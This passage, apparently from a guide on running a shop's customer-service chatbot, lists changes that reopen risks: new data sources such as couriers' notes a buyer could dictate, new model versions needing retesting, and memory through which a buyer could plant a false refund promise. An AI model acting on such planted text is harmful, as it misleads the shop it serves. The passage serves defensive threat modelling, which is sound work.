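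- A new data source brings new authors. If the chatbot started to read couriers' notes, the team would have to ask who can write them and whether a buyer could dictate one at the door.
- A new model version may fail where the old one passed. The team should repeat all the tests, including the honest requests, and keep the old version available until the new one passes. The contract with the supplier should require notice before any change.
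- Memory would carry text from one conversation into the next. A buyer could mention on Monday that staff had promised a refund, and on Friday the chatbot might find that promise among its own notes. Starting each claim in a fresh context would no longer protect the shop unless the program left those notes out.
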